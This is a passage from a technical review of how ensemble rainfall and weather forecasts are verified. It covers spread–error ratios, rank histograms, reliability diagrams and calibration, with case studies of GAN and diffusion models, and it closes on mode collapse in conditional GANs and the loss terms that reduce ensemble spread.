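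The usual remedy is to subtract b² and o² from the squared error first. Dirkson and Buehner (2025) stress in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* that this must be done at each location before averaging over the map, since a wet bias in one place and a dry bias in another would otherwise cancel. However, subtracting the measurement error is not always right for generative models. A model trained on the same radar or satellite product used to test it may have learned to reproduce the product's errors, in which case its spread already includes them.

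Bias and excess spread can offset each other, as in the averaging test of the previous section. In one of Dirkson and Buehner's simulations, the forecasts were too low by 0.3 and the members' variance was too large by 0.09, the square of that bias, so the ratio of spread to error was 1.

In another of their examples, adding noise to the members to raise a low ratio of spread to error makes the forecasts worse. The simulated forecasts have no bias, but when the weather departs from normal, each member's departure tends to be twice as large as it should be. In units of the weather's standard deviation, their formulas give a spread of 0.63 and an error of 1.0, so the ensemble appears to need more spread. The right correction is to halve every member's departure from normal, which reduces both the spread and the error to 0.32 and brings the ratio to 1. Adding noise until the ratio reaches 1 leaves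 the error at about 1.0 and makes the exaggeration worse.

Dirkson and Buehner examined five-day summer temperature forecasts from Canada's operational 20-member ensemble. Over much of the southeastern United States, spread matched error once the bias was removed, even though the members' temperatures varied too much from day to day. They therefore recommend checking directly, at each place, whether members and observations have the same mean and the same variance over time, and whether members correlate with the observations as strongly as with each other.

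### When errors cancel

In the example of calm and stormy days, a model might have a spread of 5 mm every day. Its average ratio would be 1, the same as for the perfect ensemble, but its spread would be five times the error on calm days and only 71% of the error on stormy days. The forecasts would cause needless concern on calm days and understate the risk on stormy days. *Scale-Recursive Rectified Flows* warns of the same problem with rain intensity, since too much spread in light rain can offset too little in heavy rain.

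Errors in spread can also cancel when averaged over lead times. Leutbecher cites a comparison of three global ensembles in 2002, all of which had too much spread early in the forecast and too little later on. Spread can also grow with lead time and still be too small. In the model with the ratio of 0.43, spread grew steadily, but the error grew in proportion, so spread remained too small relative to error.

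The spread-error ratio can also vary with spatial scale. *Scale-Recursive Rectified Flows for Few-Step Precipitation Ensembles* tests a flow model that builds each rain map in a chosen number of steps, and compares spread with error within separate wavelength bands. After conversion to the form used here, the ratio was between 0.82 and 0.91 in every band with 16 steps. With four steps, it fell to between 0.26 and 0.38 at wavelengths of 2 km and longer, and to between 0.41 and 0.77 at shorter wavelengths. The section on scores for whole maps covers spread by spatial scale for the nowcasting systems LDCast and STEPS.

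### Sorting events by spread

Sorting events by their predicted spread can show whether spread and error match on calm days as well as stormy ones. Leutbecher sorts all cases at one lead time by spread and divides them into 20 groups of equal size. For each group, he calculates the square root of the average variance and the root-mean-square error of the ensemble mean. On a plot of error against spread, the groups from a good ensemble lie along the diagonal, after correction for ensemble size.

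He applied this to four leading global ensembles in the winter of 2008–09, using the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather patterns. One day ahead, three of the four had too much spread in the groups with the largest spread and too little in those with the smallest. The Canadian ensemble was closest to the diagonal, but its mean had the largest error of the four. The ECMWF ensemble had less reliable spread at this lead time but a much more accurate mean, and the best overall probability score.

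The check needs groups of events because one event is little help in judging spread. Suppose a large, perfect ensemble has a spread of 2 mm and its errors follow a bell curve. The error of its mean is then below 0.25 mm in 10% of events and above 3.3 mm in another 10%. The Glossary of Meteorology's *Spread skill correlation* describes spread as an estimate of the expected error, not the error in an individual case. A weak correlation between spread and error across events therefore does not prove that an ensemble is bad. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, argue that the correlation should be higher where spread varies more from day to day, and that spread is most useful for predicting error when it is unusually large or small.

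The model with a spread of 5 mm every day would still pass this check, because all its groups would sit at the same point on the diagonal. *Assessing the ensemble spread error relationship* therefore separates this check from the question of whether the spread varies enough between cases to justify running an ensemble. Sorting the cases by another quantity, such as the forecast rainfall, could reveal the constant spread if the model predicts more rain on stormy days. Sorting by observed rainfall would be unfair, because even a perfect ensemble tends to forecast too little rain for the days that turn out wettest.

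Small ensembles need particular care because their measured spread can differ greatly from the true spread by chance. If four members are drawn from a bell curve with a true spread of 2 mm in every event, the measured spread will be below 1.3 mm in a quarter of events and above 2.3 mm in another quarter. The error is the same in both groups, so even a perfect ensemble appears to have too little spread in the first group and too much in the second. With 50 members, the measured spread is typically within about 10% of the true spread, and the problem nearly disappears.

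Kühbacher and colleagues used the check on several forecast models for the Lorenz equations. The models whose forecasts differed only through small changes to the starting state were clearly underdispersed. The models closest to the diagonal all added randomness that persisted from one time step to the next, but even they fell further short of it as lead time increased.

### A GAN for West African rainfall

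Sagna, Lguensat and Diatta (2026) test a GAN's spread in unusual detail in *Statistical Downscaling of Daily Precipitation from ERA5 Atmospheric Fields to IMERG*. Their model estimates daily rain over West Africa during the monsoon season, from June to October. Its input is ERA5, a global reconstruction of past weather on a 0.25° grid, and its target is IMERG, a satellite rainfall product with 0.1° cells (about 11 km). They trained the model on the 2000 to 2018 seasons and tested it on the 612 days of the 2021 to 2024 seasons.

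The model first uses a conventional network without noise to produce one smooth rain map per day. The GAN's generator then adds a different random correction to this map for each of ten ensemble members.

For single cells, or pixels, the spread–error ratio was 0.92, close to the target. The other published scores fit this result. With a root-mean-square error of 8.99 mm per day for the ensemble mean, the ratio implies a spread of about 7.9 mm per day. The formula from the previous section then predicts an error of 11.70 mm per day for a single member, and the team measured 11.71. The mean of an infinite number of members should have an error of about 8.6, almost the same as the smooth map's 8.58. The GAN thus added realistic variation with almost no loss of accuracy in the mean.

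A second test, of how often the observation falls outside the range of the ten members, was less favourable. If the observation and the members are exchangeable, the observation has a 1 in 11 chance of being the largest value and the same chance of being the smallest, so it should fall outside the range in 2/11 of cases, or 18%. It fell outside in 27% of cases, 14% above the range and 13% below. The team counted only cases in which the satellite or at least one member had 1 mm or more, so that the many dry cases would not dominate.

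If the errors followed a bell curve with the same width everywhere, a ratio of 0.92 would put roughly 21% of observations outside the range, less than the 27% found. This comparison is rough because rainfall is far from a bell curve. The ratio also depends mostly on heavy rain, where squared errors are largest, while the count of observations outside the range gives every case the same weight. Spread that was about right in heavy rain and too small in lighter rain would produce this pattern.

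The shortfall was clearest over large areas. When the team averaged the rain over 2° by 2° boxes before calculating the ratio, the ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.76. They also compared two power spectra, which show how much a map varies at each spatial scale. One was for the difference between two ensemble members, and the other was for the difference between a member and the observation. In a perfect ensemble, the two spectra are equal at every scale.

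| Wavelength | Power of member differences, as a share of the power of errors | Implied spread–error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 62% | 0.67 |
| 300 km | 96% | 0.96 |
| 100 km | 103% | 1.03 |
| 50 km | 115% | 1.16 |
| 25 km | 92% | 0.92 |

The last column gives the ratio of spread to error, s/e, calculated from the published shares. Here s is the standard deviation of the ensemble members, and e is the root-mean-square error of the mean of a very large ensemble. The mean squared difference is 2s² between two members and s² + e² between a member and the observation. The share q is the first divided by the second, so s/e = √(q/(2 − q)).

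The members differed too little at 1,000 km and slightly too much at 50 km. The ratio for single pixels combines all scales, so the excess spread at 50 km partly offset the shortage at 1,000 km.

Members can vary enough in individual pixels but too little in regional totals. A 2° box contains 400 pixels. Suppose the forecast error in each pixel has a variance of 100, of which 10 comes from a regional error shared by the whole box and 90 from local errors that are independent between pixels. Suppose the members also have a variance of 100 in each pixel, but only 5 is regional and 95 is local. For single pixels, the ratio of the members' standard deviation to that of the error is exactly 1. Averaging over the box divides the local variance by 400 and leaves the regional variance unchanged. The error variance of the box average is then 10 + 90/400 = 10.2 and the members' variance is 5 + 95/400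 = 5.2, so the ratio of standard deviations falls to 0.72. Testing only single pixels would not reveal that half of the regional variance was missing.

In the real model, bias may account for some of the shortfall in spread relative to error. Sagna and colleagues report a bias of only −0.15 mm per day over the whole domain, but a single member was too dry along the western coast and too wet in the southeast. Averaging the rain over a box cancels most of the random local error, so regional biases like these make up a larger share of the error that remains. The team compared spread with total error, which includes these biases, as do their error spectra. Repeating both calculations after removing each pixel's average error would show how much spread is missing.

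Someone who needs the rainfall in a single pixel could use the ten members almost as they are. For the average over a river basin of about 50,000 km², roughly the size of a 2° box, the members' range would be too narrow. Without bias correction, their spread would have to be about 30% larger to match the error.

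## Calibration

The spread–error ratio shows whether an ensemble is wide enough on average, but most users of rain forecasts act on probabilities. A flood office that receives a 30% probability of heavy rain needs to know whether heavy rain follows about 30% of such forecasts. The forecasts are *calibrated* if, at every forecast probability, heavy rain occurs about as often as predicted.

### Calibration and sharpness

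For a yes-or-no event, such as rain above 5 mm per hour in a town, calibration means that

P(event | forecast probability = p) = p

for every p that the forecaster issues. The same idea extends to the whole distribution of rain amounts. Every forecast distribution has a 10% quantile, which is the value with 10% of the probability below it. Over many occasions, the observation should fall below that value 10% of the time, below the 50% quantile half the time, and so on for every percentage. In *Distributional Regression U-Nets for the Postprocessing of Precipitation Ensemble Forecasts*, Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024) call this probabilistic calibration, and note that it is the most used of several definitions.

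*Sharpness* is how concentrated the forecast probabilities are, whatever happens afterwards. A forecaster who mostly issues probabilities near 0 or 100% is sharp.

Calibrated forecasts can be useless. Suppose rain exceeds 5 mm per hour in the town in 3% of July hours. A forecaster who issues 3% for every July hour is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast is the same under a clear sky as before a thunderstorm. A second forecaster uses the radar and issues 30% for one hour in ten and 0% for the rest. If rain exceeds 5 mm per hour in 30% of the hours given 30% and in none of the others, these forecasts are also calibrated, and they are much sharper.

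Price and colleagues value forecasts with a standard model in which protection costs C, and an unprotected user loses L if the event happens. Users do best if they protect themselves whenever the probability exceeds C/L, which is 20% when C = 1 and L = 5. In 1,000 hours the event happens 30 times, so users of the constant 3% forecast never protect themselves and lose 150. Users of the radar-based forecast protect themselves in the 100 hours when it gives 30%, pay 100 and lose nothing more. But the rule depends on calibration. If the radar-based forecast gave 10% instead of 30% for those hours, its users would never protect themselves and would also lose 150.

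### One event cannot test a probability

A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. For any other forecast, it is weak evidence. If one forecast gives a 20% chance of rain and another gives 50%, rain favours the 50% forecast by a factor of 2.5, and no rain favours the 20% forecast by a factor of 1.6.

Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, and measuring it precisely takes a large one. If an event has a true probability of 20% on each of N independent occasions, its observed frequency has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/N), which is 4 percentage points for 100 occasions and 1.3 for 1,000.

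Testers usually measure calibration by pooling forecasts, for example all those in which the model gave an event a probability of about 20%. The result describes the pool as a whole. It applies to tomorrow's forecast only if the model's errors tomorrow will resemble those in the pool, which is doubtful if the pool has few storms and tomorrow brings one. Narrower pools make this assumption safer but contain fewer events.

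In a simulated system, such as the Lorenz equations of the previous section, a tester can estimate the true probability of a single event. The tester picks many hidden states that agree with the same observed past, runs each one forward and counts the outcomes. The states must differ because a deterministic simulation always produces the same future from the same state. A thousand runs would show whether the true probability was near 20%. This method assumes that a model that does well in the simulated system will also do well in the real atmosphere, and the simulation cannot confirm that assumption.

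A physics-based ensemble can also serve as the reference, since it supplies many outcomes for each event. Brecht and Bihlo (2023) did this for rain over northern Europe in *Towards replacing precipitation ensemble predictions systems using machine learning*. ECMWF runs one unperturbed forecast, the control, alongside its perturbed members. Brecht and Bihlo trained ten conditional GANs, each to turn the control's rainfall forecast for the next three days into one ensemble member. They used separate GANs because a single network with ten outputs produced less variety. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether a single GAN can use its noise input to produce a suitably varied ensemble.

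On forecasts from 2022, the generated ensemble and ECMWF's had almost the same CRPS and very similar rank histograms, a measure of calibration described below. A calibrated ensemble should have flat rank histograms, but neither ensemble did. Brecht and Bihlo suggest this may be due to their choice of reference. They ranked both ensembles against the start of later control runs, which come from the same ECMWF model, rather than against measured rain, and they tested only whether the two ensembles were alike.

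The study is therefore good evidence that GANs can imitate a physics-based ensemble, but weak evidence that their forecasts are calibrated. Similarity to ECMWF's ensemble would show calibration only if that ensemble is itself calibrated, because a good imitation copies its faults. Similar pooled histograms also do not prove that the forecasts are similar, since two ensembles could be too narrow equally often but on different days.

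### Building and reading a rank histogram

The rank histogram is the usual check of a whole forecast distribution. For one event and one place, the tester counts how many of the K members lie below the observation. The *rank* is that count plus one. If the members are 0, 2, 3, 6 and 9 mm per hour and the observation is 4, three members lie below it, so the rank is 4 out of a possible 6. The tester repeats this for many events and places and plots the share of cases with each rank. For a river basin's total rain, the tester first adds up the rain over the basin in each member, then follows the same steps.

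If the observation and the K ensemble members are exchangeable, the observation is equally likely to take any of the K + 1 ranks, so the rank histogram is flat. Each bar then holds 17% of the cases with five members, 9% with ten and 2% with 50.

An underdispersed ensemble produces a U-shaped rank histogram, because the observation often falls near or beyond the lowest or highest member. An overdispersed ensemble produces a dome-shaped one. If the members tend to be too high, the observation mostly has a low rank, and the histogram slopes down from left to right.

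The table below gives the shapes for a very large ensemble, with the ranks grouped into fifths. The figures are rounded percentages of cases, calculated for observations and members that both follow bell curves.

| Forecast | Lowest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Spread 37% too small | 30 | 14 | 13 | 14 | 30 |
| Spread 50% too large | 10 | 25 | 30 | 25 | 10 |
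| Too high by one standard deviation | 56 | 21 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| Too high in half the cases, too low in the other half | 30 | 14 | 12 | 14 | 30 |

### Errors that cancel or mislead

The ensemble in the last row of the table has the correct spread in every case, but it is biased by one standard deviation, upward in some cases and downward in others. Its histogram is almost the same U shape that an ensemble with too little spread produces. A team that widened the ensemble in response would be changing a spread that was already correct and leaving the biases in place.

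Errors can also cancel completely in a pooled rank histogram. Suppose a three-member ensemble is slightly too wet in the mountains, where the observation has ranks 1 to 4 in 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of cases. On the coast it is too dry, and the percentages are reversed. If both regions contribute the same number of cases, every bar of the pooled histogram is 25%. The meteorologist Thomas Hamill warned in 2001 that unreliable ensembles can have flat histograms and that biases can look like a lack of spread.

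A forecaster who relies on the long-run climate also gets a flat histogram. Suppose an ensemble draws its members from both the calm and stormy days of the previous section, with standard deviations of 1 mm and 7 mm, regardless of the day's weather. The range of its middle 80% of members would contain the observation on 80% of all days, as it should, but it would do so on every calm day and only 60% of stormy days.

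Separate histograms for each region, season or range of forecast rainfall can expose such errors, but grouping by observed rainfall would again be unfair.

Errors in the observations also distort the histogram. If a perfect ensemble has a spread of 2 mm per hour and the rain measurements have an independent error of 1 mm per hour, each outer fifth holds 23% of the cases instead of 20%. The usual remedy is to add random errors of the same size to each member before ranking, unless the model has already learned to reproduce the measurement errors.

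### Dry areas

Rain forecasts also produce ties, because the observation and many of the members are often exactly zero. In *IRENE*, a study of radar nowcasting in Italy, Camilletti, Franch and colleagues (2026) break these ties at random. If the observation and seven of the ten members are dry, any rank from 1 to 8 is consistent with the data, so they draw one of the eight with equal probability. Always choosing the lowest rank would create a large false peak on the left of the rank histogram.

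They also set all values below 0.037 mm per hour to zero, in the observations and in every model's output. Without this step, a model whose lowest output was 0.01 mm per hour would seem too wet at every dry point.

Random tie-breaking is correct, but it can hide faults. When the observation and all members are dry, the random ranks form a flat histogram, whatever the model does when it rains. Such cases can be very common. In random samples from the RainAtlas training data, Lemaire and colleagues found that 83% to 97% of grid cells were dry, depending on the region. If 80% of cases are completely dry and the observation has the lowest of 11 ranks in 25% of the others, the lowest bar is

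0.8 × 9.1% + 0.2 × 25% = 12.3%

The bar should be 9.1%, so the fault looks mild, but the true figure for the cases with rain is nearly three times what it should be.

Leaving out the completely dry cases solves this. In West Africa, Sagna and colleagues kept only the cases with at least 1 mm of rain in the observation or in any member. This rule is fair because it treats the observation like one more member. Keeping only the cases with observed rain would make even a perfect ensemble look miscalibrated. For example, if ten members and the observation each had an independent 10% chance of rain, the observation would be the highest value in 62% of the cases with observed rain.

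### Neighbouring pixels and tests of flatness

A national radar map has over a million pixels, but they do not provide a million independent tests. If a rain band arrives late, the forecast is wrong across the whole band at once. For n values with an average correlation of ρ between pairs, the equivalent number of independent values is

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 10,000 pixels and an average correlation of only 0.05, that is about 20.

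This matters for statistical tests of flatness. The classic one is the chi-square test, which compares the number of cases n_r in each rank with the expected number e = N/(K + 1):

χ² = Σ (n_r − e)² / e

The test assumes independent cases. If a tester treats every pixel as independent, ordinary chance variation looks like strong evidence of a fault.

Pic and colleagues avoid part of the problem by testing each grid point separately over 365 daily forecasts. They studied corrections to the 17-member ensemble of Météo-France, the French weather service, for three-hour rainfall in southern France. An observation can take any of 18 ranks relative to the 17 members, so if the forecast is perfectly calibrated, each rank should occur on about 20 days, give or take 4. They used the Jolliffe-Primo-Zamo test, which refines the chi-square test by testing for particular shapes in the rank counts, such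 as slopes and waves.

The raw ensemble's histogram was consistent with being flat at only 6% of grid points. Fitting a separate statistical model (a quantile regression forest) at each point raised this to 93%. At the common 5% significance level, even a perfect forecast would fail this test by chance at about one point in 20. A neural network that corrects the whole map at once passed at 74% or 77% of points, depending on the type of distribution it predicted.

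The neural network failed mostly where rainfall is heaviest, which a single histogram for the whole region would not have shown. Pic and colleagues suspect that three years of training data contained too few heavy events. Yet the network was better than the forests at distinguishing occasions with more than 10 mm of rain from the rest, so it was more useful for heavy-rain warnings despite being less well calibrated.

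For comparing models, the size of a departure from flatness is often more informative than a test result. With enough data, a test will reject any real model. Camilletti and colleagues use the root-mean-square deviation

RMSD = √[ Σ (p_r − 1/(K + 1))² / (K + 1) ]

where p_r is the share of cases with rank r. The expected height of the bars depends on K, so values from ensembles of different sizes are not directly comparable.

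Either kind of summary needs error bars that allow for dependence. Price and colleagues handle this well when they compare the scores of global models. They average each score over the map, then draw 10,000 resamples using whole blocks of consecutive forecast times. The same procedure would work for the bars of a rank histogram.

### Reliability diagrams

A rank histogram covers all rain amounts, while a *reliability diagram* tests the forecast probabilities of one event, such as rain above a chosen threshold. The tester takes the share of members above the threshold as the forecast probability and sorts the cases by this probability into bins such as 0–10% and 10–20%. For each bin, the diagram plots the observed frequency of the event against the average forecast probability. A calibrated forecast lies on the diagonal. Points below it mean the event happened less often than forecast. A sharpness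 histogram, which shows the number of cases in each bin, usually accompanies the diagram.

Small ensembles deviate from the diagonal of a reliability diagram even when they are perfect. Suppose the true probability of heavy rain is 10% on half of all days and 50% on the other half, and a perfect model has four members. When all four members predict heavy rain, the forecast probability is 100%, but heavy rain occurs 50% of the time. When none do, the forecast probability is 0%, but heavy rain occurs 13% of the time. These gaps arise because the member counts are noisy estimates of the model's true probabilities, and the most extreme counts are partly due to chance. Rank histograms do not have this problem, because the expected height of their bars already accounts for the number of members.

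In *DEUCE v1.0*, Harnist, Pulkkinen and Mäkinen (2024) used reliability diagrams with 48 members and ten bins to compare the DEUCE neural network with two extrapolation methods, STEPS and LINDA-P. DEUCE makes one-hour nowcasts from Finnish radar data, estimates its own uncertainty and draws members from the resulting distribution. Its reliability curve was generally close to the diagonal, but its probabilities were slightly too low, most clearly five minutes ahead. At longer lead times and higher thresholds, all three methods tended to give probabilities that were too high, especially LINDA-P.

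The team summarised each diagram by the *expected calibration error*, the average distance from the diagonal weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |f_b − o_b|

Here f_b is the average forecast probability in bin b and o_b is the observed frequency. For rain above about 1.3 mm per hour, DEUCE had the lowest error (0.0054, against 0.0066 for STEPS and 0.0084 for LINDA-P). Above about 5.7 mm per hour, STEPS had the lowest error (0.0011, against 0.0020 for DEUCE), although DEUCE's curve was closer to the diagonal in some of the diagrams for high thresholds and long lead times.

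Harnist and colleagues explain that at high thresholds nearly all forecast probabilities fall in the lowest bin, which then dominates the average error. For example, suppose 9,900 forecasts of 1% are exactly right and heavy rain follows only 40 of 100 forecasts of 80%. The average error is 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004, which looks excellent, but the high probabilities that would trigger a warning are twice as large as they should be. The diagram and the sharpness histogram show this, so a paper should not report the average error alone.

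The Finnish results also show that a model with a flat rank histogram can still give poor warnings. STEPS had a flat histogram, while DEUCE's showed a slight dry bias and too much spread at short lead times. But DEUCE was better at giving higher probabilities to the points where heavy rain then fell. For rain above about 25 mm per hour, DEUCE scored 0.71 and STEPS scored 0.61, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

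### GenCast's early overdispersion

GenCast, the global diffusion model, illustrates how the choice of reference affects a histogram. Price and colleagues used ERA5, which GenCast also learned from, as their reference. They ranked the weather of 2019 among 50 ensemble members at every grid cell and forecast time. They made a separate histogram for each of ten quantities, including temperature two metres above the ground and humidity at two heights.

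The histograms were very flat beyond a lead time of one to three days, depending on the quantity. Most were flatter than those of ECMWF's ensemble, and all were flatter than those of an ensemble made from GraphCast, an older neural network that gives one forecast per starting state. The team made the GraphCast ensemble by varying only the starting state, and its histograms were U-shaped.

For the first two or three days of the forecast, GenCast appeared overdispersed, with a spread–error ratio above 1. Price and colleagues attribute this to the use of ERA5 as the reference. They start the members from ERA5 plus small perturbations that represent uncertainty in the starting state, but compare the forecasts with ERA5 alone, as is standard practice. Because the perturbations average to zero, ERA5 lies at the centre of the starting states, while the real atmosphere could lie anywhere among them.

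If ERA5 were the truth, the best ensemble would have no spread at a lead time near zero. A model tuned to score perfectly on this test would therefore leave out a real source of uncertainty. This explanation is convincing because it follows from how the team built the starting states, and because the effect fades as forecast errors grow. Some of the excess spread in the first days may still be genuine. A comparison with weather stations, after allowing for their measurement errors, could separate genuine excess spread from the effect of treating ERA5 as the truth.

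The flat histograms are evidence of calibration at single grid cells. They pool results over the globe and the year, however, so opposite errors in different regions could still cancel out. The evidence of calibration is weaker for rain. GenCast's rain histogram was significantly flatter than that of ECMWF's ensemble, but Price and colleagues left rain out of their main results because they lacked confidence in ERA5's rainfall data.

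### Current practice in rain forecasting

Recent rain studies treat calibration as one check among several. Lemaire and colleagues used rank histograms and the spread–error ratio to test eight-member ensembles from four generative downscaling models on RainAtlas. They judged all four models well calibrated in their training regions, and the standard diffusion model the best calibrated. An eight-member ensemble has only nine ranks, so these histograms give little detail about the extremes.

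Camilletti and colleagues tested three versions of their nowcasting network with ten members each. They trained the first with a variant of CRPS, added a discriminator for the second, and for the third also penalised errors in the power spectrum. All three had nearly flat rank histograms up to two hours ahead. The bar for the lowest rank was about 12% at short lead times, compared with 9% in a flat histogram, and the bar for the highest rank was similarly raised at 90 and 120 minutes. The RMSD stayed below 0.015 throughout. For STEPS, the bar for the highest rank grew to about 15% at two hours, a sign that it forecast too little intense rain. DGMR, which the team did not retrain on Italian data, had a strongly U-shaped histogram.

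The histograms cover all valid points, including dry ones, so the departures are probably larger where it rains. This affects all the models, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the absolute figures.

Both studies also selected test maps with a probability that rises with the observed rain, to avoid testing mostly on dry weather. This has the same effect as grouping cases by the observation. Suppose the tester is twice as likely to select a case when the rain at one point exceeds the median of a perfect forecast. Two thirds of the selected observations would then lie in the upper half of the ensemble, and the forecast would seem too dry. This could explain part of the raised highest bar in the Italian study. Weighting each case by the inverse of its selection probability would correct for this effect.

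The Italian results are encouraging for GANs, because the version with a discriminator had the flattest rank histograms of the three at long lead times. But its training relied mainly on the CRPS variant, which rewards the right amount of spread, and gave the discriminator a small weight. In a storm over the Ligurian Sea, that version also broke the compact core of heavy rain into scattered intense pixels, a fault that rank histograms for single points cannot detect.

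## Mode collapse and too little spread in GANs

DGMR's U-shaped rank histogram in the Italian test fits a common complaint about conditional GANs, that their ensemble members are too similar and the observation often falls outside their range. Researchers tend to call this mode collapse, but they use the term for several faults that have different causes and need different tests.

### Three failures under one name

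A *mode* is a peak in a probability distribution or, more loosely, a kind of outcome. *VARGAN* (Mohammadjafari, Cevik and Basar, 2021) defines mode collapse as producing only some of the modes in the training data. A nowcasting GAN with this fault might predict in every member that a shower will die out, although such showers often grow. Bendel and colleagues also use the term for a generator that ignores its noise input and so produces identical members for an event. A GAN can also produce every kind of outcome in the right proportions but make the members of each kind too similar.

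Suppose a shower is equally likely to weaken to about 2 mm per hour or strengthen to about 12, with a standard deviation of 1 mm per hour around each value. The table shows how very large ensembles with each fault would score over many such events. The model that ignores its noise always gives 2 mm per hour, and the one whose spread is too narrow has a standard deviation of 0.3 mm per hour around each value.

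| Forecast | Spread (mm per hour) | Spread–error ratio | Observations in the lowest or highest tenth of the ensemble | Forecast probability of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5.1 | 1.00 | 20% | 50% |
| Never shows growth | 1.0 | 0.14 | 60% | 0% |
| Ignores its noise | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Too narrow around each value | 5.0 | 0.98 | 40% | 50% |

Ignored noise is the easiest fault to find, because a tester only has to run the model twice on the same past and compare the two maps, without any observations. To find a missing kind of outcome, the tester has to define it, for example "the shower grows", and compare its forecast probability with how often it happens. If the members cluster too tightly around each value, the rank histogram has peaks at both ends and in the middle. The spread–error ratio does not reveal this fault because nearly all the spread comes from the distance between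 2 and 12.

Image researchers' tests for mode collapse don't transfer easily to weather forecasts, because nobody has a complete list of the kinds of weather that can follow a given radar map. *Mode Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Image Synthesis* (Mao, Lee and colleagues, 2019) sorted training images into groups of similar pictures, then counted the groups whose share of the generated images didn't match their share of the training images. The paper tested Pix2Pix, a GAN that turns a plan of a building's front into a photograph. Its outputs for the same plan were nearly identical, with an average feature distance of 0.0003. Adding a reward for variety raised that distance to 0.1894, but the number of mismatched groups fell only from 14.4 to 12.4. The group test pools images of different buildings, so a generator can fill many of the groups even if its noise input has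 no effect.

### One future per past

The training data for a nowcasting GAN contain only one recorded future for each set of past radar maps, whereas a GAN trained to draw dogs has many pictures of dogs to learn from. Bendel and colleagues point out that, with only one example per input, training does not reward the generator for varying its output when the input is fixed. A generator that ignored the noise and returned the recorded future for every training past would match the training data exactly, and no discriminator could tell the two apart.

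With unlimited data, the adversarial loss would reward variety, because the conditional Wasserstein loss reaches its minimum only when the generator's distribution matches the true one for practically every past. Real training falls between these extremes because networks treat similar pasts alike. In the earlier example of ten boxes, the shower was equally likely to fall in box 4 or box 5. If the archive holds 100 afternoons that look the same to the discriminator, about 50 of them have rain in box 5. The discriminator can then detect a generator that always chooses box 4. If the archive holds only one such afternoon, the discriminator has no basis for detecting the missing variety. Variety should therefore be hardest to learn for rare storms, although this is a deduction and not a measured result.

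Mao and colleagues suggest another reason. A conditional GAN's input is usually large and highly structured, while the noise is small and unstructured, so the generator tends to rely on the input. For a full British map, DGMR receives about 7.9 million rain rates and 15,360 random numbers. This ratio alone does not prove that DGMR neglects the noise, but random numbers hardly help a generator reduce its errors, while the radar maps help a great deal.

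The lack of repeated pasts also makes testing harder. In *Adversarial sampling of unknown and high-dimensional conditional distributions*, Hassanaly, Glaws and colleagues (2021) note that methods which estimate the true distribution from data fail when each value of a continuous input has at most one matching example. The researchers first estimate the mean and variance of the possible outcomes for each input, for instance with a separate neural network, and compare the generator's samples with these estimates. A network can estimate a variance without repeated inputs because it also learns from similar ones, but its errors then affect the test results.

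### What error penalties do to spread

Most forecasting GANs add an error penalty to the adversarial loss to keep the forecasts close to what happened. This penalty also discourages spread, as the formulas from the section on single-run scores show. With a squared error on each member, the expected penalty is v + b² + s², where v is the variance of the weather, b is the error of the members' mean and s² is the members' variance. With a squared error on the mean of K members, the last term shrinks to s²/K, but the minimum is still at s² = 0 for any finite K. Bendel and colleagues prove that, for whole images, minimising the squared error of a K-sample mean gives the correct mean and no variance if the generator can freely set the mean and covariance of its samples.

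Ohayon and colleagues had introduced such a penalty to prevent collapse. With infinitely many samples it would not affect the spread, but they used eight, which adds a penalty on the spread of s²/8. Bendel and colleagues blame this term for the collapse of that GAN in the MRI experiment.

The proof covers only the error penalty, while the adversarial loss can pull the other way. In a simple model of the balance, the adversarial loss rises as c(s − σ)² when the spread s departs from the correct value σ, and the error penalty adds λs²/K. The total is lowest at

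s = σ / (1 + λ/(cK))

If λ equals c, penalising each member gives half the correct spread, while penalising the mean of eight members gives 89% of it. If λ is eight times c, these fall to 11% and 50%. Real losses are more complicated, but the example shows why the same kind of penalty can greatly reduce the spread of one GAN and hardly affect that of another.

Sagna and colleagues also used the squared error of an eight-member mean to train their West African rainfall GAN, which had a spread–error ratio of 0.92 for single pixels. They write that averaging members reduces the penalty on differences between them but does not reward those differences. Their loss also includes the squared error between each member's maximum rainfall on the map and the observed maximum. Because this term is calculated for each member separately, averaging does not reduce its penalty on variation in the maximum.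 The ensemble could therefore understate the uncertainty about the day's heaviest rain even if its spread is about right elsewhere.

DGMR uses the absolute difference between the observation and the mean of six members, so the proof for squared errors does not cover it. The same conclusion follows from the formula, though this is an inference, not an experimental result for DGMR. The average of |m − y| over all possible six-member means m is never less than the error of their average. Replacing varied members with identical ones that have the same mean therefore cannot raise the expected penalty. DGMR's weighting does not change this, because the weight depends only on the observed rain.

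If the rain and the members follow bell curves with the same mean and variances v and s², and the weights are ignored, the expected penalty is 0.80 · √(v + s²/6). This penalty is 8% higher when the members have the correct spread than when they have none. If each member were penalised separately, the difference would be 41%. Averaging six members therefore weakened the pressure towards identical forecasts but didn't remove it. The Italian test can't show whether the remaining pressure caused DGMR's lack of spread, because the model was trained only on British radar.

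According to Bendel and colleagues, an absolute-error penalty also caused another GAN, Pix2Pix, to collapse. Its designers then replaced the noise input with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, to get some variation.

### Remedies

One remedy is to give the critic two maps at once. Adler and Öktem's critic receives the input with either one real and one generated image or two generated images. In the ten-box example, if the generator always chooses box 4, two generated maps always agree, but a generated map agrees with the observation only half the time. The critic can detect the collapse just from generated pairs agreeing too often. It can learn this from all events together, so the same past doesn't have to occur twice.

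The discriminator in the older PacGAN receives several real images or several generated ones together. Forecasters cannot copy this directly, because they have only one real future for each past. Adler and Öktem proved that their change does not alter which generator is optimal under the Wasserstein loss. In practice, Bendel and colleagues found that this change prevents complete collapse but leaves much room for improvement.

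Their own remedy combines an absolute-error penalty on the mean of P samples with a reward for the samples' standard deviation. For bell curves with the correct mean, the expected loss is

0.80 · √(v + s²/P) − β · s, with β = √(2 / (πP(P + 1)))

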